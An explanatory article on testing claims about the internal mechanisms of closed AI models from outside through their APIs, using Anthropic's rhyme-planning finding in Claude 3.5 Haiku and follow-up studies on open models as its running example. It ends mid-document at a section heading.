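# Testing claims about the internals of closed AI models from the outside

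## What a mechanism claim says and what an API user can check

Large language models are neural networks that continue text, and most of the strongest ones are closed. The company that trained a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) private. Everyone else sends text through a paid programming interface, called an API, and reads the reply. Some of these companies also publish mechanism claims, which are findings about which internal steps or representations produce a model's output. If the model is closed, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements behind the claim. Outsiders can only predict how a model with the claimed mechanism would behave and check whether this one behaves that way.

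In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make one of the best-known mechanism claims, about a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They claim that the model had "rabbit" ready as a target before it wrote the first word of the second line. The couplet alone cannot show this, because a model that improvised word by word and settled the rhyme only at the end could have produced the same line. But the researchers worked at Anthropic, so they could read the network's internal state at the line break, where they found activity that they interpreted as "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" part, the model changed the middle of the line to lead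 up to "habit". An API customer cannot read that state or suppress any part of it.

### From activations to circuits

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It writes one token at a time, running the text so far through a stack of layers to produce each one. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another, and the layers between them, called MLPs, process information at each position separately. The numbers these layers compute are the model's activations.

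Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron is typically involved in several unrelated functions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they can interpret as representing one concept, such as "rabbit" or "rhymes with *it*". Lindsey and colleagues got their features from a transcoder, a more interpretable substitute that they trained to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLP layers. It had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at any moment.

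A circuit is a set of features and the causal connections between them that together produce a behaviour. To find one, the team drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph starts from the token the model produced and traces back through the features that contributed to it, the earlier features that contributed to those, and so on to the prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so the team pruned the weak nodes and connections, grouped the remaining features by hand and named the groups.

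Strictly, such a graph describes the substitute, not Claude. The transcoder reproduces the original activations imperfectly, and the team makes up the difference with "error nodes", which have no interpretation. The attention layers have no substitute. The team takes Claude's attention pattern on that prompt as given, so the graph cannot explain why information flowed from one word to another. In one of the team's published circuits, an important interaction seems to run through the attention pattern, and the graph does not show it.

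For these reasons Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them with interventions on the original model. They raise or lower a group of features while Claude runs, a technique known generally as steering, and compare the results with the graph's predictions. They fixed the names and groupings of features before measuring any effects, which guards against relabelling them to fit the results. However, the interventions hold activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so the method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. The team puts most weight on changes in the model's output, which do not have this problem.

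The team reports that the method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes that they selected. They describe the selection as a biased sample, shaped by what the tools can detect, and add that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On the other three quarters of prompts, the model may work differently, or the tools may fail. The team presents the case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism of a given kind operated on a given prompt. The claim that "Claude plans its rhymes" is much broader, and the broad version is usually the one an outsider can test.

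*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. An outsider cannot carry out the first two. But the review defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. If a claim about a mechanism can be used to predict behaviour, anyone with an account should be able to look for that behaviour.

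### What the API gives and what it withholds

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort outside access into four levels. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the model samples. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any procedure on the model without copying it, and white-box access is complete. Circuit tracing requires close to white-box access. Ordinary API customers have close to black-box access, and Anthropic's customers moved closer to that level during 2026.

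Every API returns sampled text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system draws one. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, which Lindsey and colleagues used to generate their couplet, the system takes the most likely token. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects temperature and two related settings, and earlier versions already refuse non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later models. Without temperature zero, a tester has to sample many times and count the results to find out what a model is most likely to write.

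Watermarking may also distort the counts slightly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, text from three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, but Sonnet 4.6 text may lack it when the caller changes the sampling settings. This suggests that the watermark is added during sampling. If so, the counts reflect the watermark's effect as well as the model's behavior.

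Log-probabilities would make much of the counting unnecessary. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens, so a single call could show how much more likely "rabbit" was than "habit". Customer reports on whether OpenAI's recent models return them are mixed. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users quote an error message that rules out log-probabilities for reasoning models, but one user reports still getting some from GPT-5.1. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, someone replied to Jiri_Podivin in 2025 that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Gemini's native interface.

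Prefill matters even more for the cases ahead. It is text that the caller places at the start of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. A tester can use it to force the opening words of a line of verse and see how the model completes the line, which is about as close as an outsider gets to intervening in the middle of a computation. In 2025 Anthropic documented prefill as a standard technique, although it did not work with extended thinking. The company then withdrew it, starting with the Claude 4.6 models. Prefill can also return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on October 7, 2026, according to that model's release notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that still accept prefill, retires on November 30, 2026.

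As a partial replacement, the tester can insert the text as an earlier, finished reply and ask for the rest in a new turn. But starting a new reply is different from continuing a half-finished sentence, and that difference could determine the result when testing a claim about what happens mid-line.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning. The customer supplies examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer queries the result without holding the weights. Tlaie and Farrell class comparing a model before and after fine-tuning as light grey-box work. Fine-tuning is awkward for testing mechanism claims because the fine-tuned model is no longer the network that the claim describes. A surprising answer could come from the original mechanism or from the extra training.

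The models behind the most famous claims have been retired. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on July 21, 2025 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, almost eleven months after the rabbit paper appeared. Requests to a retired model fail. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic runs, and partners' dates can differ by months. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* page, for example, put the end of the older Claude 3 Haiku at August 23, 2026, against April 20 at Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. For now, outside evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of what people recorded while it ran, plus tests on other models. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for customers, but it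 is a different network, so testing it is of limited use for checking a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Hidden reasoning in "direct" answers

Many mechanism claims concern what a model does between reading a question and producing the next token. To test one, an outsider needs a no-CoT test, in which the model must answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought, or CoT). Models normally used to answer this way, but current models often write out steps, hidden from the customer, before they give a visible answer.

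Anthropic returns these steps as encrypted "thinking blocks", and Haiku 5.5 omits their text unless the caller asks for a summary. A tester might want to change the question but keep the model's reasoning, to see which one determines the answer. On the affected accounts and models, however, the API returns an error if anything before a thinking block has changed. The caller can remove the block, but then the model no longer receives the reasoning.

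Customers can switch reasoning off only on some models. Anthropic lets customers turn off up-front thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 at effort settings up to "high". Trying to disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. OpenAI lists seven effort settings for its reasoning models, from "none" to "max", though a given model may accept only some of them.

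Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, asked six closed models questions about images, such as which of two overlapping shapes lies in front, and compared "direct" answers with answers given after visible step-by-step reasoning. At the default effort, which was high, the models used hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of the direct queries, depending on the model and the set of images, so labelling the direct calls "no CoT" would have been wrong at least half the time. On those queries, the study was comparing visible plus hidden reasoning with hidden reasoning alone. These figures come from visual questions, and a plain question of fact may well trigger less hidden reasoning.

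Zhang then repeated the direct calls at the lowest setting that each API accepted:

| Model | Lowest setting | Calls still using hidden reasoning, easier image pairs | Harder image pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | minimal | 22.8% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 0.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | none | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | 0% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the lower setting and returns no reasoning-token counts, so a tester cannot tell which of its answers were direct. The sixth model, HY4, has no documented low setting. In a later part of the study, it accepted the setting "none" but still returned reasoning text on 80 of 1,752 calls.

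Where an API does report counts, a tester can keep only the replies with zero reasoning tokens. This helps, but it tends to select easy questions, because the model reasons more on hard ones, as the two right-hand columns suggest. The filtered results may therefore overstate how well the model answers harder questions in one step.

The same study shows how hidden reasoning can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. Zhang gave each closed model its own earlier description of an image, swapped the image for one with the opposite depth order, and asked for the answer again. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed the old text. Zhang had queried only the last three with reasoning off, so the split could come from the reasoning setting or from a difference in how the models process images, and Zhang notes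 that the two explanations are confounded. GPT-6 Astra did follow the new image on 59 pairs where it used no reasoning tokens, which is some evidence that reasoning does not fully explain the split, although the model's own behaviour determined which pairs those were.

### Four kinds of test

With this equipment an outsider can go about testing a mechanism claim in roughly four ways.

The most demanding test is to derive a prediction from the reported circuit. For example, if a model chooses its rhyme word at the line break, the words in the middle of the line should already lead towards it. Such a test is useful only to the extent that it can distinguish the claim from a rival explanation, meaning a different mechanism that would produce the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe image-recognition models that identify elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape of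 the animal. Ordinary photographs of elephants show both, so someone had to devise a picture for which the two explanations predict different answers.

Consistency across prompts is easier to check. The tester rephrases the question, translates it or swaps the names, and checks whether the model tends to succeed or fail on all the versions together. A single mechanism handling every version would produce this pattern, but so could a model that had memorised each version separately. Inconsistent results are also hard to interpret if the original claim was only that the mechanism operates on some prompts.

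Developers occasionally let the public talk to a steered variant, a model in which they have turned one feature up or down. The prominent case is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to users in 2024. Outsiders can see the result of an internal intervention in such a model, but the developer chose which feature to change and by how much. Outsiders cannot raise a different feature by the same amount, which is the comparison they would most want.

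The remaining option is to study an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, as a stand-in. Researchers can run the whole programme on it, including interventions, but their findings may not hold for the closed model. Mechanisms can change with scale even within one company's models. Lindsey and colleagues found that features overlapped more between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

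### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a test result with what one believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

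Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a mechanism claim a 60% chance of being right and that it has one serious rival, so the prior odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A planned test will succeed with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if the rival is true.

- If the test succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%.
- If it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The odds fall to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

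The success raises the claim's probability by nine percentage points, while the failure would lower it by thirty-three. This imbalance is common in outside tests. A rival explanation is only worth considering if it accounts for the behaviour people have already seen, so it will often predict the next success too. Testers can make a success count for more by finding a case where the rival predicts a different result. If the success had a probability of only 0.1 under the rival explanation, it would have raised the claim's probability from 60% to 93%.

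Multiplying ratios can also mislead, because it is valid only if the tests are independent both when the claim is assumed and when the rival is assumed. If ten versions of the test were independent in this way and all succeeded, ten factors of 1.5 would raise the probability of the claim from 60% to almost 99%. Ten paraphrases of one question are not independent, since a model that gets the first one right by the rival's route will probably get the others right by the same route. The ratio for the second test should therefore use the probability of success given that the first test succeeded. If this is 0.95 under the claim and 0.9 under the rival, the ratio is about 1.06, and the second success raises the probability of the claim from 69% to 70%. A different sort of test, in which the rival would have to fail for a different reason, provides more evidence than another dozen paraphrases.

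Failed predictions also need careful interpretation. A mechanism claim predicts an API reply only when combined with assumptions about the test. For the rabbit claim, these would include that the model did no hidden reasoning before writing, that text inserted into its reply did not disrupt the rest of it, and that a successor model works like the retired one. When the prediction fails, the claim or any of these assumptions may be wrong.

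The calculation can include the possibility that the set-up is broken. Using the same invented numbers, assume a 30% chance that it is broken and that success is then a coin toss whether or not the claim is true. A failure now has probability 0.22 under the claim (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 0.43 under the rival, a ratio of about 0.51. It lowers the claim's probability from 60% to 43%, compared with 27% if the set-up were known to be sound. A success is also slightly weaker evidence than before, and raises the probability to 67%.

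The obvious abuse is to blame a broken set-up only after the prediction has failed. Testers can guard against this by checking the auxiliary assumptions separately and in advance, for instance by reading the reasoning-token count on every reply, or by trying the test on an open model whose mechanism researchers already know. They can also write down beforehand whether the claim covers the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues claimed that planning happened in particular poems. If another couplet shows no trace of planning, that is evidence against the claim that Claude generally plans its rhymes, but hardly any evidence against what they reported about the rabbit couplet.

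## Rhyme planning in Claude: tests with prompts and prefilled text

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers who studied the rabbit couplet set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan ahead. They expected the circuit for the last word to have two parallel paths, one favouring words that made sense and the other favouring words that rhymed.

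The attribution graph for "rabbit" instead showed that features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyme sound. On the newline token, those rhyme features activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features later contributed to the features that made the model output "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by steering the model. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and raised a "green" feature from another poem, trying this at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they steered at the newline. This is hard to explain as improvisation, because a model that picks its rhyme at the end of the line should be most sensitive to interference there. The team also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features that prepare a comparison. This fits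 the earlier finding that suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line. When the team let the model rewrite the whole line under steering, with 500 samples per experiment, the model restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. If they injected each word once per poem, that is 35 out of 50. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word. The injected endings mostly broke the rhyme, so this test shows that such features can control how a line ends, but not that the model forms such a plan unaided in those poems. The evidence for unaided planning is weaker, since the team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other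 half, their transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

In a funding proposal on the grants site Manifund, Jim Maar and Daniel Paperno objected that the evidence came from a single prompt. The objection is fair for the newline experiment but not for the 25 poems. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) adds that the team did not report how strongly it steered the model, and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result end to end. The steering strength matters because the best value varied 25-fold between set-ups in Jacopin's own experiments on open models.

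### What each part of the claim predicts

Jacopin divides the finding into three claims: that the intervention works at one position, that this position is the newline, and that a plan is present there. A different division is more useful for someone who sees only text.

- The model anticipates the rhyme. If so, changing the sound at the end of the first line should change the early words of the second line by more than the change in meaning explains.
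- It has a specific word in mind. The endings should then bunch on one or two words even when many rhymes would fit, and the early words should suit those particular words.
- It stores that word at the newline. The opening word of the second line should already depend on the rhyme, although other mechanisms would produce this too.
- It writes towards the word. Its own unfinished lines should be easier to complete with a sensible rhyme than similar lines that it wrote with no rhyme in view.

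Jacopin's pairs of poems could be used to separate the effects of sound and meaning. The poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each version. In the control pairs, the last words differed but rhymed with each other. He wrote the poems for an experiment on internal activations, but they would also work as prompts. If the opening of the next line changes more when the rhyme changes than when only the word changes, the model is responding to sound before it needs a rhyme.

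Nobody appears to have published a prompt or prefill test of rhyme planning on Claude or any other closed model. The designs below are proposals, and their couplets and expected figures are invented. Three use prefill, so they need an older model that still accepts it. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) calls planning implicit when it takes place in hidden activations and explicit when the model writes it out. The claim about Claude concerns implicit planning, so all the tests need replies without hidden reasoning. Otherwise, a model that lists rhymes in a hidden scratchpad before answering would pass every test without planning implicitly.

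### Finishing a line written for another rhyme

Suppose Claude follows "He saw a carrot lying on the ground" with "And pulled it up without a single sound". The tester deletes "sound", places the rest of the line after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asks Claude to continue. Ending the line with "habit" would rhyme, but "without a single habit" is nonsense, and the sensible ending, "sound", doesn't rhyme.

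One such failure says little, because some lines are hard to finish whoever wrote them. The test needs three sets of unfinished lines on the same subject, all written by the same model and all missing only the last word:

- lines that it wrote to follow the "grab it" line
- lines that it wrote when asked for a second line that need not rhyme
- lines that it wrote for a first line with a different rhyme

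The tester prefills each of them after the "grab it" line. Raters who do not know where a line came from then judge whether its ending rhymes and makes sense. The first set must include every line the model wrote, even those that originally ended badly, because leaving those out would select for lines that are easy to finish.

A model that plans its rhymes should do best on its own "grab it" lines, because it wrote them to lead up to "rabbit" or "habit". It might succeed on 85% of those, 35% of the unrhymed lines and 20% of the lines meant for another rhyme. A model that improvises wrote its "grab it" lines without planning the rhyme, so it should succeed on them about as often as on the unrhymed lines, or about 35% of the time. If only a third of ordinary openings can be finished with a sensible rhyme, a model that improvises cannot produce good couplets 85% of the time.

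The choice of last word is much less informative than the gap in success rates, because a model that plans its rhymes and one that improvises both try to rhyme, and often succeed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave open models lines that the models had composed while steered towards another rhyme. Once the steering stopped, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. A line written for a different rhyme may therefore mainly make the ending less coherent.

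To score rhymes, Jacopin used a pronouncing dictionary and compared words from the last stressed vowel onward. A program that applies this rule only to the last word of each line will compare "it" with "rabbit" and miss the rhyme.

The more serious problem is the prefill itself. A model trained on its own replies may do badly when continuing a line it would never have written, for reasons unrelated to rhyme. To check for this, the tester can ask the model to finish all three sets with no requirement to rhyme. If it still does badly on the lines it would not have written, the original gap is not good evidence of planning.

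### Small words that depend on the ending

Another test is to sample many second lines and check whether an early word, such as "a" or "an", correlates with the final word. A naive version of this test always succeeds. English requires "an owl" and "a hawk", so the article will match the noun even if the model wrote the article without planning the noun and then picked one that fit. In general, early and late words in any coherent sentence depend on each other, whichever the writer chose first.

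The tester has to vary the rhyme instead and see whether the article changes. Take these two first lines:

- He woke to hear a sudden howl,
- He woke to hear a sudden squawk,

In both cases, the prefill starts the second line with "And in the branches saw". The natural rhymes are "an owl" and "a hawk". If the rhyme already affects the choice of article, the model should write "an" more often after "howl". If it affects only the choice of noun, there is no such reason to expect a difference between the two cases.

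The difference may have another cause, since "squawk" suggests "hawk" by meaning as well as by rhyme. The tester should therefore run the same text as prose, without asking for a rhyme, and subtract any difference found there from the difference in the rhyming test. If the model improvises its rhymes rather than planning them, little difference should remain.

If "an" appears 20% of the time in three of the conditions and 40% in the verse with "howl", a tester with about 140 samples per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting the extra twenty points. If planning occurs in only half of couplets, the average effect falls to ten points and the required sample almost quadruples. The tester should also spread the samples over many couplets, because a thousand replies to one couplet would give a precise estimate for that couplet only.

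Even a clear success would show only very short foresight, because the article comes just before the noun. Testing for longer foresight requires words that depend on the rhyme but come earlier in the line. For example, "mouse" is a likely rhyme after a first line ending in "house", and "mice" after one ending in "rice". A model that plans the rhyme should therefore write "there was" more often in the first case and "there were" more often in the second.

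Maar and Paperno compared a steered model with an unsteered one and recorded the first position at which the most likely next word changed. An outsider can use their measure to compare the second lines a model writes after two first lines with different rhymes. The earlier the second lines diverge, after accounting for the prose control, the further ahead the model must be taking the rhyme into account.

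### Cutting the line short

The tester can also follow the ending as the line develops. The procedure is to take a second line that the model has written, keep its first *k* words as prefill, and let the model finish it a hundred times. *k* runs from zero to one word short of the end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes a similar truncation procedure for open models. At each cut, the entropy of the final word measures how widely the endings spread:

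H(k) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of completions that end in the word w. Two equally common endings give one bit, and sixteen give four bits.

If the model has chosen a word at the line break, the entropy of the line's final word should be low from the start and change little. If the model improvises, entropy should start as high as the rhyme and subject allow and fall as the words narrow the choice. Planning can involve more than one candidate ending. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline, and the same prompt produces essentially the same activations there every time. The model's final choice between them can depend on the words it samples along the way.

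A fall in the ending's entropy as the line grows is not evidence of planning, because on average more context can only narrow the possible endings. Low entropy at the start of the line is also ambiguous. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so any model that rhymes well would keep using the same few. Sounds with many rhymes, such as "day" or "light", make a better test, but the model might still default to one rhyme for each sound whenever it reaches the end of a line. The tester can check for this by changing the poem's subject. If the model still uses the same rhyme, the low entropy reflects its word preferences and is hardly any evidence of when it chose the word.

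### Foresight without a stored word

All three designs contrast planning with improvisation, but there is a possibility in between. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over complete lines can be written as a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a poet is equally likely to write any of eight second lines, six beginning with "Like" and two with "Without". A model that reproduces the poet's habits must write "Like" 75% of the time. That figure reflects how many acceptable endings each opening leads to, but the model could have learned it directly from text, without representing any of the eight endings.

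Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove the general result. They start from a score for each complete response and show that a next-token model can produce exactly the same distribution. In that model, a token that does not end the response gets the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

where s is the text so far, y is the next token, r is the token's immediate reward, and V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores available at the next step. V therefore contains a summary of every possible future. In the example, with no immediate reward for either opening, V is log 6 after "Like" and log 2 after "Without", which gives the ratio of six to two. The proof concerns what a next-token model can express. It does not establish that a trained network computes V accurately, or how it would do so.

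Text that seems to head for its ending could therefore come from a model that has stored the final word, or from one that has only a diffuse estimate of how promising each opening is. How strong the evidence is depends on how hard it would be to choose the early words well without considering endings. This can be extremely hard. Suppose a text consists of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. Checking the finished text is quick, but writing the first value correctly requires knowing whether any solution begins that way. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of problem to prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no next-token model of manageable size can get all such probabilities right. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the related point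 that a model may compute each next-token probability efficiently while exact conditioning on a property of the whole sequence remains hard.

Couplets are much easier than this. The lines are short, each sound has a limited list of rhymes, and the training data probably contains the common pairings many times. Lin and colleagues also note that a large enough lookup table can reproduce any distribution up to a fixed length. A line that leads naturally into a familiar rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning, and testers should use couplets whose openings the model cannot have memorised.

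The prompt could define two invented words, "drabbit" as a kind of lamp and "molven" as a kind of boat, and ask for a second line that ends in one of them. Half of the prompts would swap the definitions. The first line would end in "grab it" in every prompt, so "drabbit" would always be the word that rhymes. Raters would then read only the first few words of the second line and guess whether it will end with a lamp or a boat.

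Every prompt contains both definitions, so if the model improvises, its openings should favour lamps about equally often in the two versions. If it considers endings in advance, it should write about light when the drabbit is a lamp and about water when it is a boat. The same pattern could also appear because "grab it" reminds the model of "drabbit", even if it doesn't plan to use the word. Repeating the test with a request for a line that does not rhyme would measure that effect.

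A reader might put the chance of a clear success at 0.7 if the model plans a specific word, 0.6 if it relies on a diffuse estimate and 0.05 if it improvises. A success would then be 14 times as likely under planning as under improvisation, but only about 1.2 times as likely as under the diffuse estimate. Prompts can therefore provide strong evidence that a model looks ahead, but much weaker evidence that it plans one particular word.

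### Parts of the claim that no prompt reaches

Prompts cannot establish where a plan is stored. When the model continues directly from a newline, it computes the first word of the new line from the activations at the newline token. If that word depends on the rhyme, the rhyme must have influenced the computation there. But the model can also attend to "grab it" at each later token and work out the candidate rhymes again, which could produce the same text as a plan stored at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they altered the newline's activations directly. An outsider can alter only words, and a changed word may affect the computation at every later token.

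For the same reason, no set of replies can show which features were active. For example, replies can't show that "habit" was active alongside "rabbit" in the couplet that ended in "rabbit", or that either feature was active only at the newline.

Behavioural tests could have helped explain why the team found no planned-word features in half of the poems. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's openings depended on the rhyme as strongly in those poems as in the others, the transcoder probably missed the features. If the openings did not depend on the rhyme, the model probably did not plan in those poems. The comparison requires the list of poems and access to the retired model.

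## Rhyme planning in open models used as stand-ins

Researchers can test directly whether an open-weight model's activations at the newline affect the rhyme. In 2026, several researchers did this with Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models.

Such a result is stronger evidence about Claude the more alike the two models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 30% chance that the stand-in is similar enough to Claude that either both plan at the newline or neither does. Otherwise the two are unrelated, and the stand-in has a 30% chance of planning there. The probability of finding this planning in the stand-in is then 0.51 if Claude does it too and 0.21 if Claude doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Failing to find it has a ratio of about 0.62. If the chance of close resemblance is only 5%, the ratios are about 1.2 and 0.93, so neither result is strong evidence about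 Claude.

An open stand-in may differ from the closed model in size, which researchers measure by the number of weights, or parameters, usually in billions (B). If a mechanism appears only in large models, its absence from a small one is weak evidence about whether the closed model has it. The two models may also differ in training, which matters because a model may plan only if its training rewarded planning. The tools used to study the open model matter too, because a poor tool can miss a mechanism that is there.

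The circuits for multi-step recall in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, and Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives this as one reason for optimism about stand-ins, but its results on rhyme are less encouraging.

### Steering the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models of 1B to 32B parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and collected 105 first lines for each. To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged the model's activations over 85 lines from each group and computed

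s = 1.5 × (average for the target rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

They added s at one layer and one token while the model processed a new first line, and then sampled second lines.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. But this is limited evidence of planning. The last word of the first line determines which sound the model has to match, so making the activations at "brick" resemble those at "pain" is much like replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. A model that didn't plan, and used the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would respond in the same way.

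Steering at the newline is more informative, because a model that doesn't plan ahead could get the rhyme from the last word without using the newline. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect appeared in both the base versions, which have only learned to continue text, and the versions trained further to follow instructions.

The team also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". It tends to be active on the newline after the first line of a couplet with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the newline.

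### Information the model has but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested separately whether the newline contains information about the rhyme and whether the model uses it. To test the first, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the eventual rhyme word from the activations at one token. They compared probes at the newline with probes at the first token after it.

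In Gemma-3 the newline probes did better at every size, and the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 the gap was clear in the largest models (32B and 70B) but indistinguishable from zero at 8B and below.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. They replaced the activations at the newline with those from a prompt that differed only in the last word of the line. The words in each pair, such as "fright" and "fear", had similar meanings but different sounds, so a change of subject could not easily explain a change of rhyme.

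In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer made 63% of second lines rhyme with the substituted word. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval is 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models, patching the newline at every layer at once produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. The rate was 1% for Qwen3-32B and 2% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme could be decoded with probes at the newline in both.

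The newline may still matter in those models despite the low figures. The original last word is still available after the patch, so the model receives conflicting information and may give more weight to the word. Maar and colleagues found some redundancy between the two in Gemma3 27B. The model could still rhyme when they stopped later tokens from attending to only the last word or only the newline, but not when they blocked both. Its lines led up to the rhyme best when both were available, which suggests that the newline also contributes during normal writing.

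The newline's role is less clear. Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the patching effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, units that carry information between tokens. These heads copy information from the last word to the newline, but that information could be the sound to match, with no particular rhyme word chosen yet. The claim that "rabbit" and "habit" were already active in Claude is stronger.

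The best open-model evidence on this point comes from Maar and colleagues, who tried to steer lines towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. Steering at the newline changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They estimated the steering direction from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so the direction may partly encode the poem's subject.

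### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

A model that plans should also choose its earlier words to suit the ending. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. The model would pass if it completed "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another word that rhymed with "brick", the last word of the deleted line. An outsider could run the same test on a closed model that accepts prefill.

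All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. A poem's subject could explain part of this, since a poem about darkness will tend to end in words like "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. But this explanation is less likely because lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates, even though the first line had not changed.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B. They used transcoders to find features for rhyme sounds at the end of the first line, then suppressed those features and boosted features for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fair success rate given that even the 14B model normally produced a full rhyme only about 60% of the time.

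They then removed the last word from each steered line and from the line the model had written without steering, and had the model complete both while still steered. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for either line. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line.

The traced circuits suggest a different way of rhyming. The larger Qwen3 models start the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line break cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to match. Boosting these features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and suppressing them cut rhyming accuracy to below 20%. This is close to the improvisation Anthropic's researchers expected to find in Claude.

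In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word became active slightly earlier. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". This short-range preparation could help reconcile the two studies, because the deleted-word test counts any wording that favours the rhyme, including a stock phrase in the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is stricter but may also be less sensitive. They kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished both lines, which could have hidden a modest advantage from the wording.

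### The smallest models

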